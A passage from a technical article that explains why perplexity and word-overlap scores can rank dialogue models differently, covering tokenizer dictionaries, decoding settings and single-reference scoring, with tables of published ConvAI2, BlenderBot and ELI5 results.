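| Full reversal, narrow margins | ELI5: BART, multi-task | 24.2, 24.9 | Average ROUGE 20.4, 20.7 | Shuster and colleagues |
| Full reversal, narrow margins | ConvAI2: Qwen3-4B without PsyAgent, Llama-3.2-3B with it | 29.40, 30.90 | F1 15.2, 15.6 | Meng and Chen |
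| Perplexity moves, overlap stands still | Twitter: fine-tuned, multi-task | 30.7, 38.2 | F1 9.9, 9.8 | Shuster and colleagues |
| Overlap moves, perplexity stands still | IGC: fine-tuned, multi-task | 11.9, 12.0 | F1 38.4, 41.4 | Shuster and colleagues |
| Agreement | ConvAI2: Hugging Face, ADAPT Centre | 16.28, 31.4 | F1 19.5, 18.39 | Dinan and colleagues |
| Agreement | ELI5: multi-task, sequence-to-sequence with document | 32.7, 55.1 | ROUGE-1 28.9, 28.3 | Fan and colleagues |
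| Agreement | DailyDialog: fine-tuned, multi-task | 10.4, 12.0 | F1 18.2, 16.2 | Shuster and colleagues |
| Agreement | Wizard of Wikipedia, seen topics, no Wikipedia text: GE-Blender, KG-Blender | 16.5, 18.6 | F1 16.7, 15.5 | Lian and colleagues |

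## First explanation: perplexities were computed on different dictionaries

Some of the reversals above involve models that probably split text into different tokens, such as Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, which come from different companies. Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the human reply becomes under each model's dictionary. Overlap scores avoid this problem because the scoring software splits every finished reply into words the same way. A model could therefore have a better perplexity because of its dictionary, while another model predicts the person's words better and also gets the better F1. If this happened often, many reversals would disappear once researchers put the perplexities on a common scale.

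### How the dictionary changes perplexity

In the earlier example, a model had a perplexity of 5.2 on "i have two dogs at home", with each word as one token and a probability of 0.1 for "dogs". Suppose a second model's dictionary contains "dog" and "s" but not "dogs", and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.125 and then "s", which is easy to guess after "dog", a probability of 0.8. The product is again 0.1, so both models give the human reply the same probability. The negative log-probabilities still add up to 9.90, but the second model's perplexity is only 4.1 because that total is averaged over seven tokens instead of six.

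Larger dictionaries generally cut text into fewer tokens. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which presents a family of language models built mainly for Romanian, gives the exact relation for byte-pair encoding that starts from single bytes. Every merge turns two neighbouring tokens into one, so

tokens = bytes in the text − number of merges applied

Byte-pair encoding starts with the word "dogs" as four bytes and needs three merges to make it one token. It learns frequent merges first, so a small dictionary lacks most of the merges that would turn rare words into single tokens.

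The effect is easy to remove if the token and word counts are known. Write L for the total negative log-probability of the reference replies, T for their number of tokens and W for their number of words. Then

perplexity per token = exp(L / T)

perplexity per word = exp(L / W) = (perplexity per token)^(T / W)

The relevant quantity is the total L, which measures how likely the whole human text is under the model. In the "dogs" example, T/W is 7/6, and 4.1 to the power 7/6 is again 5.2.

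Converting perplexity from per token to per word can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A has a per-token perplexity of 12 and its dictionary averages 1.6 tokens per word, while model B has a per-token perplexity of 18 and averages 1.2 tokens per word. Per word, A's perplexity is 12^1.6, or about 53, and B's is 18^1.2, or about 32, so B predicts the text better despite its higher per-token perplexity. If B also has the higher F1, the published perplexity and F1 scores rank the models in opposite orders, but they would rank them in the same order after conversion.

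Much smaller differences in token count can matter, because the ratio is an exponent. If a dictionary cuts the same text into 5% more tokens and the total L stays the same, a perplexity of 20 becomes 17.3. Two models tie on total log-probability when

tokens for A / tokens for B = ln(perplexity of B) / ln(perplexity of A)

The formula gives a quick test for any reported reversal. If A has the better perplexity, it shows how many more tokens A's dictionary would have to produce from the same text to account for the entire advantage.

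There is also some evidence that the two kinds of score agree when every model's perplexity is measured over the same unit. *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (2018) tested models that write Wikipedia articles from source documents, and measured perplexity per word piece. It found that training for lower perplexity went along with higher ROUGE and better human ratings. However, the paper suggests that this may be partly due to Wikipedia's uniform style, which chatbots' replies don't share.

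### Bits per byte and unknown words

Words are an awkward unit because programs disagree about what counts as one. Characters and bytes are less ambiguous. Dividing the total by ln 2 turns it into bits, so

bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Bits per character is the same calculation with characters as the unit. "i have two dogs at home" has 23 characters including spaces, so it comes to 0.62 bits per character whether "dogs" is one token or two. If words average five characters including spaces, the invented model A needs 1.15 bits per character and B needs 1.00. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a forum post about comparing language models, lists bits per character among existing remedies, along with perplexity per byte, which the developers of the llama.cpp software have explored. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, while an accented letter or an emoji takes several.

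None of these units helps if one model doesn't have to predict all of the text. This happens with a closed word list like that of Olabiyi and colleagues, where one "unknown" symbol stands for every word left out. The symbol is fairly easy to predict because it covers thousands of rare words. Suppose the human reply is "i have two labradors at home". A model that can write any word might give "labradors" a probability of 0.0005 and have a perplexity of 12.6 on the whole reply. A model with a small word list only has to predict the unknown symbol in that position. If it gives the symbol a probability of 0.04, and the other five words the same probabilities as the first model does, its perplexity is 6.1.

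The shorter the word list, the more often the model gets this help. The conversion formula can't correct for this, because L now describes an easier text. A fair comparison would have to divide the unknown symbol's probability among all the words it might stand for. The advantage doesn't carry over to F1 if the software compares the reply with the original human sentence, since the symbol won't match "labradors". A small word list can therefore improve perplexity while lowering overlap scores.

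Byte-pair encoding largely solved this problem, since it can build rare words from smaller pieces. *Self-Attentive Model for Headline Generation* (2019) lists eliminating the unknown symbol as one of its benefits. Lower-casing causes a milder version of the same problem, because a model that never has to predict capital letters has an easier task than one that does, even if both results are in bits per byte.

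### How dialogue researchers have handled the problem

Shuster and colleagues built their dictionary from lower-cased Wikipedia articles, books and film subtitles, and they state that all their own perplexities use it. They printed earlier results beside their own without converting them to this dictionary, and their warning about different dictionaries applies to those earlier results.

In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) similarly warn that the perplexities of their BlenderBot models are not directly comparable when the dictionaries differ. The smallest of the three models has 90 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and a dictionary of about 55,000 tokens, while the versions with 2.7 and 9.4 billion parameters use about 8,000. On Reddit comments, the 90-million model has a perplexity of 25.6 and the 2.7-billion model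 has 13.3. The larger model is very likely the better predictor, but some of the gap arises because its smaller dictionary cuts text into more pieces.

In 2022, Meta (formerly Facebook) published figures that make it possible to estimate the size of this effect. Its researchers tested a large language model called OPT-175B on several dialogue datasets and compared it with earlier chatbots, including the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. They converted all perplexities to the dictionary of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The next table compares the converted perplexities with those Roller and colleagues reported using the 8,000-token dictionary. "Reddit" is the model before fine-tuning on the dialogue datasets, and "BlenderBot" is the model after it. Blended Skill Talk is a dataset of conversations that mix personality, knowledge and empathy. The last column is a new calculation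 using the formula for a tie.

| Dataset | Reddit: original, converted | BlenderBot: original, converted | Extra tokens with the small dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 15.70, 18.9 | 8.74, 10.2 | 7% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 13.73, 21.0 | 8.78, 12.5 | 16% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 11.06, 11.6 | 8.32, 9.0 | 2–4% |
| Blended Skill Talk | 14.36, 17.4 | 10.08, 11.9 | 7% |

The implied token ratio is almost the same for both models on each dataset, as we would expect if the two sets of figures differ because of the dictionary rather than some other change in the test. The effect is largest on Wizard of Wikipedia, probably because encyclopedic topics involve more names and technical terms that a small dictionary splits into pieces.

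Converting perplexities to GPT-2's dictionary even changes which dataset looks harder for the Reddit model. The model's perplexity is lower on Wizard of Wikipedia than on ConvAI2 with its own dictionary (13.73 against 15.70), but higher with GPT-2's (21.0 against 18.9).

The converted figures also allow a comparison between the 90-million and 2.7-billion-parameter versions of BlenderBot, since the small model's dictionary is about as large as GPT-2's. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the fine-tuned small model has a perplexity of 17.56. The larger model's unconverted perplexity of 8.78 is half of that, but its converted perplexity of 12.5 is only about 30% lower. The comparison is approximate because dictionaries of similar size can split text differently.

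Some researchers prefer to rescale perplexities statistically. *Ask a Local* (2025) detects false statements by comparing several models' perplexities on the same answer. It describes perplexities as not generally comparable across models, because models differ in architecture and training data as well as tokenization. It therefore standardises each model's perplexities on the answer, using the mean and spread of that model's perplexity on the question. This suits a search for unusual words, but it would be a poor way to rank chatbots, because it also removes differences in how well the models predict.

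### The official ConvAI2 dictionary

The ConvAI2 leaderboard would be an obvious place for dictionary errors, since the entrants built their systems independently. If each team had used its own dictionary, even a 2.4% difference in the number of tokens could have cancelled Happy Minions' perplexity lead over ADAPT Centre.

But the organisers ran every team's code themselves and also supplied the scoring code. The archived instructions in ParlAI's *ConvAI2 Competition for NIPS 2018* required each entry to include a short script for every metric that imported the organisers' evaluation functions. Dinan and colleagues define perplexity as an average over the words of a sentence and call it a "single word" metric, which suggests that every entry was scored per word.

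Two other papers support this. One is *TransferTransfo*, by Wolf, Sanh and colleagues, which describes Hugging Face's winning entry. The entry's own dictionary came from byte-pair encoding with 40,000 merges. *TransferTransfo* reports that the competition's evaluation server produced its test results, and lists them beside the organisers' baselines. A model that predicts parts of words can still be scored on whole words, because the probability of a word is the product of the probabilities of its parts.

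The clearest evidence is in *BART* (2019), which introduced the text generator of that name. BART uses GPT-2's byte-pair encoding, but according to a note on its ConvAI2 results, the perplexities are "renormalized based on official tokenizer for ConvAI2". So an official dictionary existed, and other researchers knew how to convert to it.

In the same paper, the full-size BART has a converted perplexity of 11.85 on ConvAI2, while a smaller version trained on less data has 11.12 in another table. That table has no note about conversion, so the larger model probably looks worse only because the two figures are on different scales.

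Different dictionaries are therefore very unlikely to have caused the reversals on the ConvAI2 leaderboard. Some doubt remains about how the official word list treated unknown words, and whether every team's code passed its probabilities to the evaluation function correctly. Neither the paper nor the instructions give the size of the list.

### One text, many ways to cut it

The conversion formula assumes that L is the negative log-probability of the human text. Usually it is only the negative log-probability of one way of cutting that text into tokens. A dictionary that contains "dogs" generally also contains "dog", "s" and the single letters, so a model could write the same word by several routes. The exact probability of a text is the sum over all of them:

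p(text) = Σ p(token sequence), over all token sequences that spell the text

Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) report in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* that GPT-2's dictionary can produce "Hello, world" in 78 ways. The number of ways grows exponentially with the length of the string, but nearly all the probability usually belongs to the standard cut, the one the model saw in training. For "Hello, worl", they calculate that the sequence starting with "Hello" as one token is about 44,000 times as probable as the one that starts with "Hell" and "o" but is otherwise the same.

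A perplexity that covers only the standard cut is always slightly too high, because it leaves out the probability of the text's other cuts. If the standard cut has a share s of the total probability of a text with T tokens, the perplexity is too high by a factor of (1/s)^(1/T). For a reply of 12 tokens and a share of 90%, the factor is 1.009, so a reported perplexity of 20 should be about 19.8. The error is small, but it can differ between two models with different dictionaries.

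Recent measurements differ on how much this matters. Adding up the probabilities of every possible way to cut a text into tokens would take too long, so Vieira and colleagues developed a method that follows only the most probable cuts. They tested it on the first 4,000 bytes of a Wikipedia test set with four models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Bits per byte were significantly lower for all four models than with the standard cut alone. The models assigned a noticeable share of probability to other cuts, and the standard cut was often not the most likely one.

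*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) reports a smaller difference. It converted OLMo2-1B, an open language model, to predict one character at a time, and tested it on 100,000 documents. In bits per character, the converted model did almost exactly as well as the original did on tokens. These experiments used different texts and methods, so we can't tell from them how large the error would be for chatbot replies. It is probably too small to matter for a gap such as 33.9 against 55.1, but it could change the ranking of two models whose perplexities differ by 1%.

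Conversion to words is also becoming more exact. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) presents a general method for converting a model over tokens into a model over other units, such as bytes, ordinary written words, or the word units of the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated collection of English text. The method uses rules that rewrite one kind of sequence as another. With a method like this, researchers could calculate perplexity on much the same words that F1 counts. However, the computation can be heavy, and at the most exact settings some of the models could not finish all the test paragraphs.

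### Which reversals the dictionary can explain

The table below applies the tie formula to the full reversals from the previous section. The third column shows how many more tokens the first model's dictionary would have to produce for that model's perplexity advantage to disappear.

| Models compared | Dictionary | Extra tokens needed for a tie | Could the dictionary explain the reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
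| ELI5: BART, multi-task dialogue model | Different | 0.9% | Yes |
| ConvAI2: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B with PsyAgent | Different | 1.5% | Yes |
| Wizard of Wikipedia: KG-Blender, KnowledGPT | Probably different | 13% | Possibly |
| ConvAI2: Happy Minions, ADAPT Centre | Official one for both | 2.4% | Very unlikely |
| ConvAI2: Team Dialog 6, language model baseline | Official one for both | 3.5% | Very unlikely |
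| ELI5: language model, sequence-to-sequence (both with document) | Same | 14% | No |
| ELI5 language model: with document, without | Same | 6% | No |
| Twitter: fine-tuned, multi-task | Same | 6% | No |
| Ubuntu: fine-tuned, multi-task | Same | 11% | No |

The ELI5 comparison with BART has a second problem. The perplexity Shuster and colleagues list for it matches the 24.17 that *BART* gives for the smaller version of the model. The average ROUGE they list matches the full-size version, which scores 30.6, 6.2 and 24.3. *BART* gives no ELI5 perplexity for that version. The row therefore seems to combine two models, and it should not count as a reversal. The full-size BART may well have both a better perplexity and a slightly lower ROUGE than the multi-task dialogue model, but these figures can't show it.

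Unless Meng and Chen converted their perplexities, the reversal between Qwen and Llama is too fragile to use as evidence.

Whether the reversal on Wizard of Wikipedia is real depends on which BlenderBot Lian, Tang and Wang used. KnowledGPT builds on GPT-2. BlenderBot's 8,000-token dictionary makes about 16% more tokens than GPT-2's on this dataset. If KG-Blender used that dictionary, its perplexity of 13.8 would be equivalent to about 21 on GPT-2's dictionary, which is worse than KnowledGPT's 19.2, and the reversal would disappear. But the plain fine-tuned Blender in the same table has a perplexity of 17.3 on seen topics, close to the 17.56 that Roller and colleagues reported for their 90-million-parameter model and far from the 8.78 of the 2.7-billion version. KG-Blender therefore probably uses the 55,000-token dictionary of the smaller model, and the reversal is more likely to be real.

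The explanation fails for models that share a dictionary. Fan and colleagues applied one byte-pair encoding with 40,000 merges to all their ELI5 data, and their models write answers with the same 52,863 tokens. The language models are also trained to predict the question and the document, but the perplexities in the table cover only the answer. L and T therefore refer to the same answers and tokens for every model, so converting to per-word or per-byte perplexity would not change the ranking. The same is true of Shuster and colleagues' two models on Twitter and Ubuntu.

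Meta's 2022 results provide a further test because Meta put models with different origins on one scale. These are the ConvAI2 scores, with F1 multiplied by 100. R2C2 BlenderBot is a later chatbot of the same size as the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. OPT-175B and the Reddit model were not fine-tuned on these conversations.

| Model | Perplexity (GPT-2 dictionary) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 10.2 | 18.3 |
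| R2C2 BlenderBot | 10.5 | 20.5 |
| OPT-175B | 10.8 | 18.5 |
| Reddit | 18.9 | 12.6 |

BlenderBot has the best perplexity, but R2C2 BlenderBot's F1 is 2.2 points higher. The perplexity gap is small enough that a difference of about 1% in the token count would close it, so an imprecise conversion could still explain the gap.

The gap is wider on Wizard of the Internet, a dataset of conversations in which one person can search the web. None of the models had trained on it. OPT-175B has a lower perplexity there than R2C2 BlenderBot (12.0 against 14.6), but also a lower F1 (14.7 against 16.0). A conversion error could explain this disagreement only if the token count were off by about 8%, which is as large as the whole correction for BlenderBot on ConvAI2.

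## Second explanation: perplexity does not depend on how replies are generated

Two models that share a dictionary can still use different methods to turn probabilities into replies. Perplexity is computed without decoding, so its value on a given test set is fixed once training ends, whereas F1, BLEU and ROUGE depend on both the model and the decoder. The ConvAI2 organisers noted that beam search choices had no effect on per-word perplexity in their competition, so a team that improved only perplexity did not improve how its chatbot searched for a whole reply. A team with the better model could therefore lose on F1 because of a poor decoder. If differences in decoding were the usual cause, most reversals would disappear once both models used the same decoding.

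### One model, several decoders

The most direct evidence comes from the Dialogue Dodecathlon. Shuster and colleagues decoded their multi-task model in several ways and calculated F1 on two validation sets. The model's perplexity is the same with every decoding method, 11.3 on ConvAI2 and 8.7 on Wizard of Wikipedia.

| Decoding | F1, ConvAI2 | F1, Wizard of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy (beam size 1) | 20.0 | 35.9 |
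| Beam size 2 | 21.0 | 37.4 |
| Beam size 3 | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Beam size 5 | 21.2 | 37.9 |
| Best beam size, repeated three-token sequences blocked | 21.3 | 37.9 |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.3 | 18.7 | 31.1 |

Depending on how this one model generates its replies, its F1 varies by 2.6 points on ConvAI2 and by 6.8 on Wizard of Wikipedia. The gaps between different models are often smaller. On the same validation sets, the fine-tuned and multi-task models differ by 0.2 points on ConvAI2 and tie on Wizard of Wikipedia, and they differ by no more than 2.0 points on any of the twelve tasks. On the ConvAI2 leaderboard, eight of the nine mid-table systems are within 0.97 points of each other, which is less than this one model gained by switching from greedy decoding to a beam of three.

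The sampling scores are surprisingly low. With *p* = 0.3, nucleus sampling should differ only mildly from greedy decoding, because both choose the same token whenever the top token has a probability of at least 0.3. Other settings, such as the minimum length, may also have differed. The gains from beam search, 1.3 and 2.0 points, are more reliable.

Shuster and colleagues also scored the multi-task model on all twelve tasks with the same generation settings: a beam size of three, at least ten tokens per reply, and no repeated three-token sequences. Each cell in the next table gives the score with these settings, followed by the score with settings tuned for that task.

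| Task | Perplexity | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 11.3 | 5.6 / 5.3 | 22.2 / 38.7 | 21.3 / 21.3 |
| DailyDialog | 11.8 | 4.8 / 3.1 | 18.9 / 34.8 | 16.6 / 17.1 |
| ELI5 | 25.0 | 1.6 / 3.2 | 14.2 / 35.3 | 16.2 / 21.2 |
| Ubuntu | 23.3 | 2.3 / 3.5 | 12.5 / 26.4 | 11.2 / 12.2 |
| Twitter | 37.0 | 2.3 / 2.6 | 9.5 / 19.7 | 8.9 / 9.9 |
| IGC | 10.2 | 5.5 / 11.0 | 50.7 / 66.3 | 36.0 / 45.3 |
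| Average of all twelve | 19.1 | 4.7 / 5.1 | 20.7 / 35.5 | 18.3 / 19.9 |

Tuning the decoder raises the average ROUGE-1 by 14.8 points. The fine-tuned model's average is only 0.6 points above the multi-task model's average with a tuned decoder, so the decoder's effect here is about 25 times that of the choice of model.

On six of the twelve tasks, the multi-task model's BLEU is lower after tuning, so its tuned scores are not always the best it can achieve. This may be because it was run with settings that suited the fine-tuned model.

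### Why the most likely reply can be a poor one

Suppose 5% of people, when asked their age, reply "i don't know", and the other 95% name an age. Ages and phrasings vary so much that no other single reply accounts for more than 1%. A model that reproduced these percentages exactly would have the best perplexity possible on this question. Yet its most likely reply would be "i don't know", and a thorough beam search would choose it every time.

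Real models behave much like this. Jiwei Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), lists replies from a model trained on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. For "How old are you?", the model assigns an average log-probability per token of −0.79 to "I don't know." and −1.64 to "Twenty-five."

Google's chatbot Meena, a stronger model, has the same problem. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked it "Why do you like the ocean?" The ten best replies from beam search were nearly all variations on two ideas. The top reply was "Why don't you like the ocean?", and most of the others resembled "I don't like the ocean, I love it!" Sampling from the same model, with the same perplexity of 10.2, produced "It's pretty and soothing." and a longer reply about snorkelling and moving to Hawaii to study marine biology.

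The sampled replies come from a method called sample-and-rank. The software draws several complete replies at random and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest probability. A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draws are. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i, then

probability of drawing token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole dictionary. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a lower one favours common tokens, and a higher one gives rare tokens more of a chance. In their main experiments, Adiwardana and colleagues drew 20 replies at a temperature of 0.88.

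They also print a score for each reply, described as the log-probability divided by the number of tokens. That description can't be right for the sampled replies. The best of them scores −12.98, which would mean a typical token probability of about one in 430,000, and sampling would almost never produce a whole reply of such tokens. The replies themselves are good evidence of what the two methods produce, but the scores are not comparable between the lists.

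A dull reply doesn't necessarily have a low overlap score, though, because likely replies consist of common words, which occur in many reference replies. In the Dodecathlon, beam search had a higher F1 than greedy choice, even though it looks for likelier replies. *Teaching Machines to Converse* reports the opposite on Twitter conversations, where greedy choice has a BLEU of 4.51 and a beam of 200 has 4.31. A beam of 200 is a far more thorough search than a beam of three or five. The people who assembled this Twitter test set also selected partly for interesting replies, which puts dull ones at a disadvantage.

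### Reranking replies by mutual information

Li's remedy for dull replies was to change what the decoder looks for. Write x for the user's message and y for a possible reply. Ordinary decoding looks for the reply with the highest log p(y | x). Li subtracted a share of the reply's general popularity:

score = log p(y | x) − λ log p(y)

With λ = 1 this is the (pointwise) mutual information between message and reply, which is high when the reply is much more likely after this message than in general. "I don't know" fits almost any question, so its p(y) is high and it loses more than "twenty-five" does. By Bayes' theorem, the same score can be written as

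score = (1 − λ) log p(y | x) + λ log p(x | y)

plus a term that is the same for every reply and so doesn't affect the choice. The new quantity, p(x | y), is the probability of the message given the reply. It is hard to guess the question from "i don't know" and much easier from "twenty-five".

Suppose "i don't know" has log p(y | x) = −3 and log p(x | y) = −12, while "twenty-five" has −5 and −6. Ordinary decoding selects "i don't know". With λ = 0.5, the scores are −7.5 and −5.5, so "twenty-five" ranks first, as it does for any λ above 0.25.

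A decoder can't calculate p(x | y), the probability of the message given the reply, until the reply is complete. Li therefore used beam search with a beam of 200 to list candidate replies and then reranked them. A second network, trained on the same conversations with messages and replies swapped, calculated p(x | y). Li applied the mutual-information score only at test time, so it did not change the network that generated the candidates, which was trained for likelihood as usual.

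The experiments compared a standard model with a "Speaker Model", which also learns a vector for each Twitter user and so can imitate a particular person. The perplexities are from the development set.

| Model | Perplexity | BLEU, decoded by likelihood | BLEU, reranked by mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.2 | 0.92 | 1.41 |
| Speaker Model | 42.2 | 1.12 | 1.66 |

With either decoding method, the Speaker Model has better perplexity and BLEU scores than the standard model. But if one paper had reported the Speaker Model decoded by likelihood and another the standard model with reranking, the difference in decoding alone would have reversed the BLEU ranking. The Speaker Model would still have had the better perplexity (42.2 against 47.2), but the standard model would have had the better BLEU score (1.41 against 1.12).

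Some of the gain may have little to do with mutual information, because the reranking score also includes a bonus for length, and Li chose the weights of both terms to maximise BLEU on development data. The effect is smaller on scripts of television series. Reranking raises the standard model's BLEU from 1.60 to 1.70 there, but the Speaker Model already reaches 1.82 without it. The Speaker Model also has the better perplexity, 25.4 against 27.3, so BLEU and perplexity would rank the two models the same way even if only the standard model were reranked.

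In earlier experiments with the same method, Li chose to leave out perplexity because the method is designed to move away from the replies to which the trained model assigns the highest probability.

### How reply length changes each score

Decoders affect overlap scores largely through the length of the reply. With C words in the reply, R in the reference and M matches, the formula for F1 simplifies to

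F1 = 2M / (C + R)

Adding words to a reply raises F1 if the share of new words that match the reference is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.20, which is typical for ConvAI2, more than one in ten of the new words must match. Words such as "i", "a" and "to" can match that often without adding much meaning.

BLEU's length penalty lowers the scores of replies shorter than the reference. For a 12-word reference, it multiplies the score of a six-word reply by 0.37 and that of a ten-word reply by 0.82. Once a reply exceeds 12 words, adding more words lowers its score unless they match the reference about as often as the earlier words did. Recall-based ROUGE never falls when words are added to the end of a reply, because the reply still contains all the reference words it had before.

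Three common decoder settings control length or repetition:

- **Minimum length.** The software forbids the end marker until the reply has a certain number of tokens. Recall goes up, precision usually goes down, and the BLEU penalty shrinks or disappears.
- **Length penalty or bonus.** Every extra token lowers a reply's total log-probability, so plain beam search leans towards short replies. Take one reply of three tokens with a probability of 0.4 each and another of eight tokens with 0.6 each. Their totals are −2.75 and −4.09, so the short reply wins. A bonus of 0.3 per token changes the scores to −1.85 and −1.69, and the long one wins.
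- **Blocking repeated phrases.** Repeated words seldom earn further matches, so a reply that goes round in circles loses precision. Blocking makes the model write something else, which may match.

Blocking did not change F1 in the decoding tests on ConvAI2 and Wizard of Wikipedia, probably because short replies leave little room for repetition.

Shuster and colleagues searched for the best settings for each score separately, using the fine-tuned model. The table shows the best minimum length, in tokens, for some of the tasks.

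| Task | BLEU | F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| DailyDialog | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Cornell Movie | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Twitter | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Ubuntu | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| ELI5 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

A minimum of 50 tokens is strange for ConvAI2, where human replies average 11.9 words, and makes sense only if this ROUGE-L is recall, or close to it. The fine-tuned model scores 31.6 there. If that were a balanced mean of precision and recall, a 50-word reply would have to contain about ten of the twelve reference words in the right order. Because of the search, one row of the Dodecathlon results can also describe three sets of replies: short ones for BLEU, slightly longer ones for F1 and very long ones for ROUGE.

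Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tested the effect of length directly. They cut off the ends of their own system's answers to ELI5 questions and scored what was left. They also repeated each shortened answer until it was as long as the original.

| Share of answer kept | Mean length (tokens) | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L after repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
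| 10% | 18.2 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| 20% | 37.0 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| 50% | 93.4 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| 100% | 187.3 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

One trained model wrote all of this text, yet ROUGE-L ranges over seven points. Most of the gain comes early, and the second half of the answer adds only one point. Repeating a shortened answer helps by 0.8 points at most, so the longer answers score better mainly because they contain new words.

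Changing the decoding settings can also move two overlap scores in opposite directions. When Krishna and colleagues lowered *p* in nucleus sampling from 0.9 to 0.6, F1 on the test set fell from 25.4 to 22.9 while ROUGE-L rose from 21.5 to 23.2.

### Reversals under the same decoder and under the best one

Decoding is not the whole explanation. If it were, perplexity and overlap would agree whenever two models used the same decoder. Li's Twitter results fit this prediction, but the ELI5 results do not. All the generative models in the original ELI5 comparison used a beam of five and blocked repeated three-token sequences, and the researchers tuned the minimum and maximum length on validation data. Both main ELI5 reversals occurred under these shared settings: between the language model and the sequence-to-sequence model, and between the language model with and without the support document.

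A shared decoder may still suit one model better than another. In a published sample, the ELI5 language model's answer to how jellyfish function without brains soon starts repeating that a nerve is or isn't like a muscle. Sampling might have improved its answers more than those of the sequence-to-sequence models. But then the cause of the disagreement would be the combination of model and decoder, because both models used the same decoder.

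The Dodecathlon allows a different test, in which each model uses the best settings found for it. On the Ubuntu validation set, the fine-tuned model has the better perplexity, but its best BLEU is only 2.4, against 3.5 for the multi-task model, so the two metrics still disagree after tuning. The disagreement would have disappeared if the multi-task model had used the single recipe, which gives it a BLEU of 2.3.

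Better decoding can also create reversals. On four other tasks, the fine-tuned model is better on both perplexity and the tuned validation scores. With the single recipe, however, the multi-task model's BLEU rises enough to pass the fine-tuned model's best score on all four.

| Task | Perplexity: fine-tuned, multi-task | Best BLEU, fine-tuned | BLEU, multi-task: tuned, single recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
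| DailyDialog | 10.2, 11.8 | 4.4 | 3.1, 4.8 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 11.1, 11.2 | 3.6 | 3.5, 4.8 |
| Cornell Movie | 19.8, 21.9 | 2.5 | 2.1, 3.3 |
| LIGHT | 18.7, 19.0 | 2.6 | 2.5, 2.9 |

This comparison is new, and it assumes that Shuster and colleagues calculated BLEU the same way in both sets of results. If they did, giving each model its best decoder adds four disagreements with perplexity and removes none of the solid ones.

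The reversal on Twitter, where the multi-task model has worse perplexity but better ROUGE-1, is harder to judge. It also remains after tuning, with validation scores of 19.7 and 16.7. However, the best minimum length for ROUGE-L on this task was 50 tokens, as it was on nine others, and 50 may have been the highest value in the search. The score is based on recall, so the multi-task model could be ahead only because it tends to write more after reaching the minimum. The average length of each model's replies would show whether it does.

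In the clearest reversal on the ConvAI2 leaderboard, Happy Minions has the better perplexity and ADAPT Centre the better F1. When the two systems later chatted with paid workers, Happy Minions averaged 8.0 words per reply and ADAPT Centre 15.1. If their replies on the test set were about as long, and the human replies averaged 11.9 words, the F1 formula gives a rough estimate of how many of each system's words matched the human replies.

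| System | Words per reply | Estimated matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Minions | 8.0 | 1.6 | 20% | 13% |
| ADAPT Centre | 15.1 | 2.5 | 16% | 21% |

On this estimate, a slightly larger share of Happy Minions' words matched the reference replies, but ADAPT Centre scored higher on F1 because it wrote almost twice as many words. About one in eight of the extra words matched, and one in twelve or thirteen would have been enough to raise F1. A higher minimum length might therefore have closed much of the gap for Happy Minions. The estimate can't show whether the short replies came from the decoder or from what the model had learned, but it makes decoding a much better explanation for this reversal than the dictionary.

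### What to report

To separate the effect of the model from that of the decoder, a paper needs two sets of overlap scores, one with the same decoder for every model and one with settings tuned for each model on validation data. It should also state which score was used for tuning, since settings that are good for ROUGE can be bad for BLEU. All the overlap scores in one row of a results table should come from the same replies. Readers also need the decoding method, the beam size or sampling settings, the length limits, any penalties or blocking rules, and the average lengths of the replies and the references. For sampling, the spread of scores over several runs would show how much of a gap between models is due to chance.

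Shuster and colleagues published more of their decoding details than most, including the best settings for each task and score. Missing details cause problems for other researchers. When Adiwardana and colleagues compared Meena with Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT, DialoGPT's trained model was public but its decoding script was not, so they wrote their own decoder. It sampled from the ten most likely tokens at each step, and they warned that DialoGPT's results depended on this substitute.

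## Third explanation: overlap is measured against one reply and differs by task

An overlap score compares a chatbot's output with what one person happened to write. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a caller who reports a break-in to an emergency operator. The recorded reply is "When was this break-in?", but the operator could equally have asked whether anyone was hurt, or promised to send someone. These replies share almost no words, so a chatbot that chooses one of them scores close to zero if the person chose another, however well its decoder works.

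This could produce reversals, because the model with the better perplexity might write sensible replies that differ from the recorded ones, while a weaker model happens to stay closer to them. The problem would be worse on tasks where the conversation leaves more choice about what to say. If this were the main cause, scoring each reply against several human replies should bring the overlap ranking closer to the perplexity ranking.

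### The task sets the scale

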